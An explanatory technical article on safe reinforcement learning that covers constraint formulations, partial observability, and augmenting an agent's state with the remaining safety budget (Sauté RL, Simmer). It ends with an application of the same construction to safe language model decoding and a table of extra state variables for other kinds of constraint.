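# What an agent must observe to keep within safety constraints: observation design and state augmentation in constrained reinforcement learning

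## Constraints, costs and what the agent can see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's choices to make the total reward as large as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists typical limits, such as a cap on a robot's torque, a minimum distance from obstacles, and a maximum dose at each step of a treatment.

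An agent can reliably respect such a limit only if its input includes some information about where it is relative to the limit. What information it needs, and how much, depends on exactly how the limit is defined and on what the sensors measure.

### The constrained problem

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for each state and action. Its defining assumption is the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a second assumption that is very important here. The agent always knows its current state, however uncertain the effects of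 its actions may be.

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

To mark harm, the environment assigns every step a second number, the cost, which is never negative and stays separate from the reward. It might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The safety budget, written $d$, is the largest total cost the agent may run up over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. An MDP with a limit on cost is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing the limit, and one of the most popular is this:

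$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that policy $\pi$ might produce. Many papers also discount, multiplying the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1 so that later steps count for less.

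Many algorithms for this problem use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ and train the agent to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it while the average is under.

### On average, in every run, at every step

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a yard by one of three routes. The road is slow but has a safety cost of 0. The gravel is fastest, but it shakes the robot for eight steps, each with a cost of 1. The third route has a single drop off a kerb, with a cost of 3. The safety budget is $d=4$.

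An expected constraint limits the average total, as in the formula above. An almost-sure constraint requires the total to stay within budget with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]=1$$

A state-wise constraint ignores the total and limits each step separately, $c(s_t,a_t)\le w$ for every $t$. Let $w=2$ for the robot.

| Policy | Average total cost | Expected: average at most 4 | Almost-sure: every run at most 4 | State-wise: every step at most 2 |
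|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 0 | met | met | met |
| Always the kerb | 3 | met | met | broken |
| Always the gravel | 8 | broken | broken | met |
| Coin toss between road and gravel | 4 | met | broken | met |

The coin toss satisfies the expected constraint exactly, but half of its runs cost twice the budget. Such overruns can happen even with a well-chosen policy, because maximising reward encourages them. Suppose the gravel earns a reward of 10, the kerb 7 and the road 4. Under the almost-sure constraint, the robot does best by taking the kerb every time, for a reward of 7. Under the expected constraint, it does better by taking the gravel in one run out of five and the kerb in the others. The average cost is then exactly 4 and the average reward is 7.6, with the extra 0.6 coming entirely from runs that exceed the budget.

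Safety can also vary widely between runs without a coin flip deciding how the agent behaves. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum with a safety budget of 40. The two standard methods they tested for expected constraints learned policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average safety cost was within budget, but the cost varied widely between runs.

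The table also shows that neither the almost-sure constraint nor the state-wise constraint implies the other. The kerb route stays within the budget in every run but breaks the per-step limit, and the gravel route does the opposite. State-wise limits suit harm that earlier caution cannot make up for. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. Whether letting go is safe depends only on the robot's present state, not its earlier record.

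### When the agent cannot see the state

Real sensors rarely deliver the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent instead receives an observation at each step. The state determines only the probability of each observation, and several states can produce the same one. The naive approach is to act on the latest observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot lost in an office building would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike.

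A better response is to keep a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s')\ \propto\ \Pr(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, and the factor in front of it favours states in which the observation was likely. (The sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

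Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. A move succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction, and a robot that would hit an end wall stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief (the probability that it is in each cell) is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. From two observations that it is not at the goal, and its knowledge of the corridor, the robot can infer that it is probably at the east end.

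Add a cost and a budget, and the result is a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_R^{\pi}(b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^{\pi}(b_0)\le d$$

where $b_0$ is the belief at the start, and $V_R^\pi$ and $V_C^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost from there. The constraint is still an expected one. The average now runs over the agent's ignorance of the state as well as over chance in the world.

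### What makes a state sufficient

A state is sufficient when, given it, the rest of the past does not help in choosing actions. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) formally defines a summary of the history as sufficient if, given the summary and the action, the rest of the history changes neither the probabilities for the next summary nor the expected cost of the step. (The agent in that paper only minimises cost; if there is a separate reward, the rest of the history must not change its expected value either.) The hidden-state problem is then equivalent to an ordinary MDP with the summary as its state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also requires that the agent be able to compute each new summary from the previous one, the last action and the new observation, without the full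 record. Beliefs meet all these conditions in a standard POMDP.

However, whether a state is sufficient depends on the objective, and a constraint changes the objective. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork on the far side of the yard, either by the road at no cost or by the kerb at a cost of 3. It can then cross a short gravel patch at a cost of 2 or take a detour at no cost. If every run must stay within a budget of 4, the robot may cross the patch if it came by the road, for a total of 2, but not if it came by the kerb, for a total of 5. Its position is the same in both cases, so position alone is not sufficient for the almost-sure constraint. Adding the remaining budget, which falls by the cost of each step, makes the state sufficient.

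Under the expected constraint, the robot needs to observe only its position. Suppose half of all runs reach the fork by each route. A robot with memory could take the patch only after the road, at an average cost of 2.5 per run. A robot without memory could toss a coin at the fork. It would take the patch just as often, so its average cost and reward would be the same. The only difference is that a quarter of its runs would cost 5, which the expected constraint allows because it limits only the average cost.

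The same trick works in general because an expected total depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates the classical result that, for any policy that uses the full history, some randomised policy that uses only the current state has the same discounted frequencies. Sootla and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a policy that uses only the current state could be optimal under an expected constraint. The classical result implies that it can be when reward and cost share one discount factor. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the corresponding result for long-run average costs, under a condition on how the states connect.

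A belief, like a position, can leave out information needed to judge safety. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses the probability of staying inside a safe set for a fixed time as its objective, and treats the ordinary belief as an insufficient statistic for it. The belief describes where the system probably is now, but not whether it left the safe set earlier and returned.

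### What may be hidden

Three different things can be missing from an agent's input, and papers on partial observability tend to have only the first in mind.

The familiar case is an agent that can't observe the physical state directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains agents that see only camera images and must infer the true state of the scene from a sequence of them.

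An agent can see every object perfectly and still not observe the cost it has already incurred. An ordinary CMDP policy reads only the current state $s_t$, which need not include a running total. Partial observability makes this worse. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses a CPOMDP in which the agent receives a cost at every step, but its policy acts on a history that contains only observations and actions. Such an agent can only estimate the total. Ho and colleagues define the cost so far as an estimate of this kind, the sum of the costs expected under each successive belief. If the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its last step crossed broken glass, at a cost of 10, the estimate rises by 3, although the true cost was either 0 or 10.

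The third is the constraint itself, whose location, form or threshold may be unknown. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent observes its own state exactly but has no map of the safe set, only a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the budget as things to learn. Wachi and colleagues note that speed limits change during a drive. A driving agent that has missed the last sign therefore cannot tell whether it is speeding, even if it measures its speed precisely.

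### How close is close

"Close to violation" has at least three meanings as well.

The margin is the current distance between the constrained quantity and its limit, such as metres to a wall. The remaining budget is the part of $d$ not yet used, which Sootla and colleagues treat as an indicator of risk that the policy can learn to interpret. The third meaning is how soon a violation will occur or how likely it is. Some methods learn this quantity as a function called a safety critic. Zhao and colleagues describe one version that gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how likely an action is to lead to harm. Other methods limit the probability of a violation directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses constraints that require the system to stay in its safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, and notes that these are not equivalent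 to limits on expected cost.

Three cars on a test track must never touch the barrier and may exceed a noise limit for at most 60 seconds per session. Car A is 30 metres from the barrier and driving straight at it at 20 metres per second, with no room to steer and 50 seconds of its noise budget left. Car B is parked half a metre from the barrier, also with 50 seconds left. Car C is idling quietly 200 metres away with one second left. Only A can no longer avoid a violation. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop and will hit the barrier within two seconds even under full braking. B is closer to the barrier and C has less noise budget left, so neither distance nor remaining budget shows that A is the car in danger.

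Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use notation that captures the difference. Let $h(s)$ be the present value of the constraint, with anything above zero a violation. Then let

$$V_h^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t)$$

be the worst value still to come if the agent does everything it can to avoid it. With $h$ as minus the distance to the barrier, car A has $h=-30$, which looks comfortable. If one imagines the car running on through the barrier, full braking would stop it 10 metres beyond, so $V_h^{*}=10$ and the violation is already unavoidable. For car B both numbers are $-0.5$, since it can simply stay where it is.

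An agent with only a distance sensor would rank these two cars in the wrong order. It also needs to observe speed, because the brakes affect distance only through its second derivative (control engineers call this a constraint of relative degree two).

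## The remaining safety budget as a state variable

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) shows a robot that has to cross a circular hazard to reach its goal and incurs a cost for every unit of time it spends inside. A green path and a blue path both keep within the safety budget, and they cross on the way. A robot that takes the green path to the crossing and the blue path from there exceeds the budget.

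Suppose the budget is 4. The green path uses 3 units before the crossing and 1 after it, and the blue path uses 1 before and 3 after, so either path uses 4 in total. Switching from green to blue at the crossing uses 6, and switching from blue to green uses 2. Like the delivery robot at its fork, this robot cannot decide from its position alone, because the blue exit is safe only if at least 3 units of the budget remain.

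### Deriving the update

Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount on costs. After step $t$, the unspent part of the budget is

$$w_t=d-\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k c_k$$

One could add $w_t$ to the state directly, but it is awkward to use. A cost of $c_t$ lowers it by $\gamma^t c_t$, so the agent would also need to know the step number to tell how much cost the remainder can cover. Sootla and colleagues remove the step number in *Sauté RL* by tracking a rescaled version, $z_t=w_{t-1}/\gamma^t$, which starts at $z_0=d$. Substituting gives

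$$z_{t+1}=\frac{w_{t-1}-\gamma^t c_t}{\gamma^{t+1}}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}$$

The next value of $z$ depends only on its current value and the current cost, and the cost depends only on the state and action. The pair $(s,z)$ therefore has the Markov property.

Take $d=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and costs of 1, 0 and 2:

| After paying | Unspent budget $w$ | Rescaled budget $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 10 | 10 |
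| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 9 | 11.11 |
| 2 | 7.38 | 10.12 |

$z$ can rise even though costs are never negative, because it measures the remaining budget in units of current cost, and discounting gives later costs less weight. After two steps, a cost of 1 uses only 0.81 units of the original budget, so the 9 units left can cover a cost of 11.11. In general, $z$ rises whenever $c_t<(1-\gamma)z_t$. When $z=10$, a cost of 1 leaves $z$ unchanged, as happened in the first step. The robot could incur a cost of 1 at every step forever and stay within the budget, because the discounted total would be 10.

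Costs are never negative, so $w$ never rises, and once $z$ becomes negative, it stays negative. A limit on the final total cost is therefore equivalent to requiring $z_t\ge 0$ at every step.

With $\gamma=1$, $z$ is the remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues used this setting in all their Sauté experiments and also divided $z$ by $d$, so that it starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the budget runs out. They trace the idea to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski, who turned a limit on total control effort into an extra state variable for systems with known equations. Sauté RL works without the equations but needs the actual cost of every step, both in training and in use.

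### Sauté RL

Sauté, short for "safety augmented", leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the environment. A wrapper adds $z$ to what the agent observes and replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & z\ge 0\\ -n & z<0\end{cases}$$

Ideally the penalty $n$ would be infinite, but training needs a finite number.

The agent is penalized only once it overspends the budget, but it learns to avoid overspending in advance through the value function, which gives the expected total reward from a state onwards. If the robot is at the crossing with 1 unit left, the blue exit would take $z$ to $-2$, so that choice has a low value. With 3 units left, the same exit keeps the robot within budget and has a high value. An agent that sees only its position has to give the exit the same value in both situations.

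Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems about this construction. Theorem 1 applies when transitions and costs are deterministic. In that case, a policy that is optimal for any one of the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form, or the reshaped problem with an infinite penalty is optimal for all three.

Theorem 2 allows chance and uses a finite $n$. The paper minimises a task cost instead of maximising reward, and its assumptions are about that cost:

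- The reshaped task cost is bounded, measurable, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous. The last condition means that wherever the cost jumps, it takes the lower value at the jump itself. The jump at $z=0$ qualifies because the penalty applies only strictly below zero.
- The set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for something like a vector of motor commands).
- The probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the current state and action.

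Under these assumptions the Bellman equation holds. In terms of reward, with $\gamma_r$ as the discount on rewards, it is

$$V_n^*(s,z)=\max_a\Big(\tilde r_n(s,z,a)+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_n^*(s',z')\big]\Big)$$

This equation justifies using ordinary reinforcement learning on the reshaped problem and means that some optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$. The theorem also shows that as $n$ grows, the optimal values converge monotonically to those of the infinite-penalty problem.

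By Theorem 3, if an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem has a finite expected task cost, it is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. Such a policy satisfies the constraint because any positive probability of overspending the safety budget would make its expected task cost infinite.

Even if training finds the true optimum, the theorems do not guarantee that the trained agent will stay within its safety budget, for two reasons. The first is that the penalty is finite. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 extra reward but has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, which incurs a single penalty of $n$. The agent will take the shortcut if $n$ is below 300. With a larger $n$ it will avoid this shortcut, but it will still take one that earns the same reward with a small enough chance of exceeding the budget.

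The second gap is that Theorem 3 requires the expected task cost to be finite. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the safety budget, perhaps because a gust of wind can blow the robot into the hazard, then every policy has an infinite expected cost and the theorem does not apply. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazards in place in their navigation tasks to avoid unsolvable problems, although such benchmarks usually place them at random.

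### One policy for many budgets

The budget $d$ affects the reshaped problem only by setting the starting value of $z$. With $\gamma=1$, a robot that has spent 20 of a budget of 40 faces the same future as a robot in the same state that starts with a budget of 20. A policy that acts well for every $z$ therefore acts well for every budget, if training has covered those values.

Sootla and colleagues trained policies on the double pendulum with a budget of 60, then tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the limit. A second set, trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, stayed within the limits more reliably. Policies can transfer between budgets this way only if all the budgets share one scale. Dividing each budget by itself would start every episode at 1, so the agent could not tell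 a budget of 40 from one of 80.

### What the Sauté experiments found

Sootla and colleagues wrapped the environment for five learning algorithms. PPO, TRPO and SAC learn a policy directly from experience, while MBPO and PETS also learn a model of the environment. The main baselines were CPO, which builds the expected-cost limit into each policy update, and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC.

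The first task was to swing up a pendulum with a safety budget of 30. The cost per step was highest when the pole was 25 degrees from upright and fell to zero 50 degrees to either side of that. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and ran each policy 100 times. Every run with Sauté PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO all had runs that went over. The two model-based algorithms also stayed safe but lost some performance. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe "with probability 1", but 500 runs without a violation cannot establish that. A policy that goes over budget in one of every 500 runs on average would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 500 runs without a violation.

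For two other tasks, the paper gives costs recorded during training. In Reacher, which has a budget of 10, a simulated arm has to avoid an unsafe region. In Point Goal, a task from the Safety Gym benchmark with a budget of 20, a small robot has to reach a goal behind a hazard. Higher task scores are better.

| Method | Reacher: mean cost | Reacher: 99th percentile | Reacher: task score | Point Goal: mean cost | Point Goal: 99th percentile | Point Goal: task score |
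|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | −60.85 | 16.18 | 55.08 | 2.89 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | −61.15 | 19.21 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.68 | 10.94 | −61.17 | 18.24 | 59.78 | 2.90 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | −60.88 | 17.92 | 58.04 | 2.93 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | −61.35 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.77 |

(PID Lagrangian uses a feedback controller to adjust the multiplier more smoothly.)

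Sauté had much lower costs in its worst runs and slightly worse task scores. However, the Point Goal comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unconstrained agent's average cost was already 16.18, below the budget of 20. The expected-cost methods therefore met the constraint they were designed for without needing to reduce the average cost.

The Sauté agent hardly used its budget. At least 99 runs in 100 incurred no cost, so the remaining runs must have averaged a cost of about 19 or more, and Sootla and colleagues report a few that exceeded the limit. In a run with no costs, $z$ never changes, so an agent that drives around the hazard gains little from observing $z$.

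Sootla and colleagues provided better evidence that $z$ matters by keeping the penalty but hiding $z$ from the agent. On the double pendulum, the policy became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing markedly worse at the task. This makes sense, because the agent faced a severe penalty but couldn't observe how close it was to incurring it.

Hiding $z$ from the agent did little harm on the pendulum swing-up. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given time was about the same across runs, and the agent gained little by observing it. Sootla and colleagues conclude that the value of the extra variable can easily go unnoticed in tests with similar starting positions.

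They also varied the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100,000 on the double pendulum with a budget of 40. The 95th percentile of cost stayed between 39.4 and 39.7. The average task score was highest at $n=1000$, at 83.95, and fell to 76.42 at $n=100{,}000$. The researchers attributed the drop to numerical problems in training. Even $n=0$ discourages exceeding the budget, because an agent that exceeds it stops earning reward.

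### Simmer: raising the budget during training

Sauté RL does nothing to prevent violations while the agent is learning. Sootla and colleagues address this with Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and raises it towards the target. They had noticed that agents with small budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training. Because $d$ is the starting value of $z$, the same agent can keep learning as the budget changes.

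The next budget can be chosen in two ways. One, PI Simmer, follows a planned schedule and corrects it with a controller. After each round of training, the controller compares the observed cost with the planned budget. It then changes the actual budget in proportion to the latest gap plus the sum of recent gaps, up to a maximum step.

Q Simmer learns when to lower, keep or raise the budget. If costs are well over budget, it receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget and −1 for keeping or raising it. If costs are close to the budget, it receives 1 for keeping or raising it and −1 for lowering it. If costs are well under budget, it receives 2 for raising it, 1 for keeping it and −1 for lowering it.

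On the pendulum swing-up with an almost-sure constraint, both versions of Simmer had fewer runs over budget during training than Sauté PPO. PI Simmer was the better of the two, but someone has to supply a sensible schedule for it. Neither version removed the initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

They also ran a simpler version, which adds $z$ to PID Lagrangian, on six Safety Gym tasks. This time the constraint was a limit of 25 on average cost, and the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The table compares this version with plain PID Lagrangian. The cost rate is the cost per 100 steps over all of training.

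| Task | Return: Simmer | Return: PID | Final cost: Simmer | Final cost: PID | Cost rate: Simmer | Cost rate: PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.24 | 26.23 | 24.64 | 25.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| PointButton1 | 10.36 | 10.50 | 24.37 | 23.98 | 1.83 | 2.56 |
| PointPush1 | 10.27 | 10.50 | 25.93 | 23.55 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.97 | 27.46 | 25.31 | 22.68 | 1.78 | 2.55 |
| CarButton1 | 1.93 | 1.09 | 25.95 | 24.98 | 1.81 | 2.55 |
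| CarPush1 | 8.01 | 6.74 | 17.60 | 19.41 | 1.44 | 2.01 |

Simmer's cost rate was between 70 and 78 per cent of the baseline's on every task, but a smaller budget alone would lower the cost rate. If the four stages were equally long, the budget averaged 17.5, which is 70 per cent of 25. By the end of training, Simmer had the lower cost on only two of the six tasks. The comparison also changes both the schedule and the presence of $z$, so it can't isolate the effect of $z$.

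### Do constraints on average cost need the variable?

Sootla and colleagues claim in the Simmer paper that $z$ is often crucial for constraints on average cost as well as for almost-sure ones. The classical result explained in the previous section suggests otherwise.

Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, call it well known and cite Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained MDPs. For a problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed distribution $\mu$ of starting states, define the discounted frequency of each state and action as

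$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The expected discounted reward is then $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)Q(s,a)$ and the expected discounted cost is $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)Q(s,a)$, so both depend on the policy only through $Q$.

Now take any policy, with as much memory as it likes, and compute its frequencies. Build a second policy that looks only at the current state and picks action $a$ with probability $Q(s,a)/\sum_b Q(s,b)$. The frequencies of any policy satisfy a balance equation:

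$$\sum_a Q(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\Pr(s\mid s',a')\,Q(s',a')$$

The new policy divides its visits to each state among the actions in the same proportions as the old one. With those proportions fixed and $\gamma<1$, the balance equations have only one solution, so both policies have the same frequencies and hence the same expected reward and cost. If the problem has a solution, some randomised policy on the original state is therefore optimal.

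An optimal policy needs very little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy with no randomness. With one constraint and finitely many states, this policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that policies based only on the current state can still be optimal when there are countably many states, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar limit on randomness for long-run average costs.

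The Lagrangian method also shows this. Once training has settled on a multiplier $\lambda$, the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. Costs already incurred do not affect the future reward or cost of any action, so an agent with this objective can ignore $z$.

In the earlier crossing example, where the budget is 4, we now assume that the robot is equally likely to arrive by either path and that the blue exit is faster.

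| Rule at the crossing | Average cost | Share of fast exits | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave by green | 3 | none | 4 |
| Always leave by blue | 5 | all | 6 |
| Toss a coin | 4 | half | 6 |
| Leave by blue only if $z=3$ | 4 | half | 4 |

As at the delivery robot's fork, the coin toss does exactly as well on average as the rule that uses the past. Using $z$ here reduces the variation between runs, which matters only if someone wants more than the constraint requires.

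The table also shows the first case in which the classical result fails. An agent that can't randomise and sees only its position has to choose between the first two rows. Taking the fast exit every time would exceed the budget, so it must never take it. With $z$ it can take the fast exit half the time, because the random arrival replaces a coin flip.

Randomness in the environment can sometimes replace randomness in the policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* shows that some deterministic policy on the current state is optimal if the starting distribution and the transitions are atomless, meaning that no single state ever has a positive probability. A robot with continuous noise in its motion may meet this condition, and its policy can then use the robot's exact position in place of a coin flip.

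The result can also fail when reward and cost have different discount factors. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step and costs by 0.99, a given cost weighs more heavily against a given reward as time goes on, so the best action in a given state can change. The agent then needs to observe the time step as well as the state. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, if the constraints can be met at all, there is an optimal policy that depends on state and time up to some step and only on the state after that.

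Finite episodes raise the same issue, because a detour worth taking with 100 steps left may be pointless with two. The agent may therefore need to observe the time as well as the current state. *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) finds that a randomised policy based on these two is enough for the constrained problem.

The classical result assumes a fixed distribution of starting states and limits only the average over them. Suppose instead that the limit of 4 had to hold separately for each way into the crossing. After a green arrival, the robot has 1 unit left and can never take the blue exit. After a blue arrival, it has 3 units left and can take the blue exit every time. A policy that observes only position can't distinguish the two arrivals, so it must never take the blue exit.

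These exceptions may help explain the results in the Simmer paper. On the pendulum swing-up with a limit on average cost, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging. With $z$ added and the same settings, it almost never violated that limit. On a goal task with a large fixed hazard, $z$ also made PID Lagrangian more stable and safer. Sootla and colleagues suggest that $z$ lets the agent observe throughout the episode how close it is to a violation, whereas the standard algorithm gets that information only at the end.

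That is a reasonable argument about learning, but it doesn't show that an optimal policy must depend on $z$. Each of these experiments used three seeds, and the Simmer paper acknowledges that tuning could improve the plain Lagrangian agent. The episodes were also finite, and $z$ can serve as a rough clock because it changes as costs build up. With a discount below 1 and no costs, it grows by a fixed factor every step and is an exact clock. A baseline that observes the time but not $z$ would show whether the benefit comes from knowing the budget or knowing the time, but the paper's list of baselines does not include one. For now, the evidence supports adding $z$ as a training aid under average constraints, since it takes little computation, but such constraints do not generally require it.

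### The same variable in language model decoding

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Sauté construction to text generation by a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action is the next token. A separate cost model scores the partial answer for harm as it grows, and $z$ follows the same update as before. The language model's weights never change.

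Here $z$ adds no information, because the text so far determines every past cost and anyone with the cost model could compute $z$ from it. Tracking $z$ explicitly avoids recomputing it and gives its value directly to the part of the system that judges unfinished answers.

That part is a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that reads $z$ and the language model's internal activity. It predicts whether the finished answer will be within budget and how good it will be. The full method, InferenceGuard, samples a set of 32-token continuations, scores them and keeps the best quarter. It heavily penalizes any continuation that has run out of budget or that the critic predicts will run out. If no sample is safe, it samples again, steering away from the tokens that failed. It then repeats the process for the next block.

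Adding $z$ helps only if the method looks ahead. Ji and colleagues also tried adding it to two methods that choose one token at a time, and it did not help. In those methods, $z$ has no effect on the scores until the budget runs out, and by then it is too late to recover.

The theory closely follows Sauté RL. Theorem 1 establishes the Bellman equation for the language model's internal representation and shows that a policy that is optimal on this representation is also optimal on the text itself. This assumes that the representation preserves all the relevant costs and transitions. Theorem 2 gives the almost-sure guarantee, again assuming an infinite penalty and a finite optimal cost.

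Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, with a budget of 10. An answer counted as "safe" if its total cost was at most 10. Beaver-7B-v3 had safety training, unlike Alpaca-7B. All the search methods in the table drew 128 samples at a time.

| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
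| Model alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian score | 50.19% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.35% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beam search with $z$ | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest test of $z$, because they use the same kind of search with different scoring. The version with $z$ was safer on both models and had higher rewards. But the Lagrangian version used a fixed multiplier of 5, and another value might have done better. On Alpaca, the rest of InferenceGuard added far more safety than $z$ did. It also took about 65 times as long as the model alone.

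About 9 per cent of the Alpaca answers were over budget, despite a theorem about almost-sure safety. The theorem describes an exact optimum, but the search uses a limited number of samples and, if none is safe by the last retry, continues with unsafe ones. The same cost model also guided the search and graded the results, so 100 per cent means only that no answer was over budget by this model's scores, and people might still judge some answers harmful.

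The costs do not quite fit the theory either. Ji and colleagues assume that costs are never negative, but they report an average cost of −2.89 for Beaver alone, so some must be below zero. An answer can therefore exceed the budget partway through and be back within it by the end. This means a negative $z$ does not guarantee that the final total will break the limit, and a search that rejects every continuation with a negative $z$ will lose some answers that would have met it.

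## What different kinds of constraint add to the state

The remaining budget is the right variable when the total cost of every run must stay under a limit. Other limits depend on other facts about the past. Suppose one robot has incurred costs of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has incurred 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both have the same remaining budget $z$. But if the limit applies to the worst single step, $z$ is not enough, because the second robot's largest cost is four times the first's.

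A limit on the expected total cost usually requires no extra variable, so *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) searches only among policies that choose actions from the current state. The table shows what other limits require, where $c$ is the cost of the latest step, $b$ is the highest average cost allowed per step, and $\eta$ is a step size.

| What the limit applies to | Added variable | Update |
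|---|---|---|
| The largest cost of any step | Running maximum $M$ | $M\leftarrow\max(M,c)$ |
| The total so far, at every step | Cumulative cost $C$ | $C\leftarrow C+c$ |
| The average total of the worst runs | Remaining threshold $x$ | $x\leftarrow x-c$ |
| The long-run average cost per step | Multiplier $\lambda$ | $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda+\eta(c-b))$ |
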